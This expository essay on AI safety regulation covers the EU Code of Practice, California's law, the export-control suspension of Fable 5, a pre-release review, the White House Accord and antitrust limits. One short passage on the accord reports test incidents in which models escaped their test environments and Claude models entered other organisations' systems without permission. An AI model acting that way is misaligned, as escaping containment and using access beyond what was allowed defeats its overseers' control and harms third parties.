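The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

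The American fines are tiny for the leading companies. Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, or about $12 million a day. California's maximum fine for a single violation would have equaled about two hours of that revenue, and the EU's maximum fine about 11 days. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than a fine.

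The American laws are useful even though their fines are small. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers and bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that ignores its own framework risks a scandal and a lawsuit as well as a fine. The law has already changed what companies publish. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with it, which uses the law's threshold for a catastrophe. It is harder to know whether Anthropic also does more safety work as a result, since it already had the best safety grade in the industry.

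Neither California nor the European Commission seems to have fined a leading developer under these rules so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

The dispute reveals a weakness in laws of this kind. If a state can punish a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to make fewer promises or word them vaguely. A law that set minimum safeguards would avoid this problem, but lawmakers would have to know which safeguards work. Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can increase the danger, and that regulators have as little information about AI systems as customers do.

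Neither approach covers every follower. A small company with a very strong model can fall below California's revenue threshold. The EU has no revenue threshold, and its open-source exemptions do not apply above the compute limit, so Mistral and the Chinese developers have duties there if their models are large enough. But the Commission cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no European office, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Mistral, which is based in Paris, will be an early test of whether the EU's rules change how a careless developer behaves. The Future of Life Institute graded it last of nine companies before the Commission could impose fines.

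### The restriction of Fable 5

Governments can also stop a particular model directly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 each. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

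No other force in this field has affected a leading developer so quickly. The effect was brief, since a successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by early September. But even a short suspension hurts a company that is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

But it is not clear that such orders encourage safety work. The department stopped a model that had safeguards and came from the company with the best safety grade. If officials react mainly to what a model can do, a developer cannot avoid an order by being more careful. It may instead keep its strongest models for internal use, where fewer outsiders can examine them. An order is more useful if officials explain which safeguards would get it lifted, because developers can then build those safeguards in advance. Orders would also have to fall on careless companies more often than on careful ones to reduce the advantage of being careless.

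A regular review before release would be more predictable. In 2026 President Trump signed an order that revived a safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. A draft had given the government 90 days to examine a model, but he delayed signing it after the industry objected, and the final version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A company could run its own tests during the review, so it need not delay a release by the full 30 days.

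An American suspension or review can do little about a model that a Chinese developer has already published. If the rules hold back only American companies, foreign developers catch up, and the leading companies have a stronger argument against the rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

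- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed.

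The words about accessing outside systems clearly come from earlier incidents. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models got out of the test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

Large public companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But the law requires those checks, and an American executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

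Under Askell and colleagues' test, the accord is mostly a request for restraint. It may raise trust a little, because the companies have made the same public promise and plan to meet regularly. But it does not change what a company earns by being careless, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

Askell and colleagues compare two older examples of self-regulation. America's chemical industry has a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, and its nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power stations and spreads good practice. Observers generally regard the nuclear institute as more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can punish careless operators. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the chemical programme were reducing pollution more slowly than other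 companies. So far, the accord is more like the chemical programme.

All six signatories already had a safety framework, so the accord's main additions are the auditor and the board committee. These would make the most difference at xAI, which had reported no outside testing before release and got an F in the *AI Safety Index*. An independent audit of xAI's next major model would be good evidence that the accord had changed a developer's conduct. The accord cannot change conduct at Mistral, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which did not sign it.

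The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu takes as a sign that Sacks thought the job was done. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration therefore seems unlikely to add penalties soon.

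### What antitrust law allows

Companies that want to go further than the accord may run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that harm customers. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal almost automatically, and judge most others by their effect on competition. Companies can usually share safety research or agree on how to test a model, but an agreement to delay new models looks much more like a restriction on output.

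Companies that agree to pause AI development for safety may still break antitrust law. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban was illegal and that the safety argument could not justify it. AI companies could argue that a pause would prevent a catastrophe rather than protect their fees, but they would be taking a legal risk.

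Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. AI companies that met to set safety standards could likewise agree on a low standard that suited all of them.

Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. A company can also slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, as OpenAI did. If companies want to slow down together, the legally safest way is for a legislature to require it, because each company would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its competitors. Such a law would also make careful companies less likely to lose ground to less careful ones.

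### Do safety rules entrench large companies?

Small developers have some reason to fear that the largest companies will write the rules. In August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a new voluntary framework for the most advanced models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government kept the rules private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it. A small company cannot prepare for rules it has not seen. The accord could have a similar effect, because its six signatories plan to develop standards together, and lawmakers might later impose those standards on everyone.

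Exempting small companies reduces this problem but creates another. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model as capable as Anthropic's would escape most of California's requirements, although its model could do just as much damage. If the danger comes from what a model can do, it makes more sense to set the threshold by capability or by the computing power used in training, as the EU does. The start-up would then have to pay for expensive tests out of a much smaller budget.

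It is unclear whether entrenchment is bad for safety. In several models of the race, developers take more care when there are fewer of them. But having fewer developers would raise prices and give those that remain more power, and established companies can be careless too. Governments could instead pay for some of the tests. The AI Security Institute already examines AI models from large companies, and if it did the same for small ones, they could meet the same standard at a lower cost.
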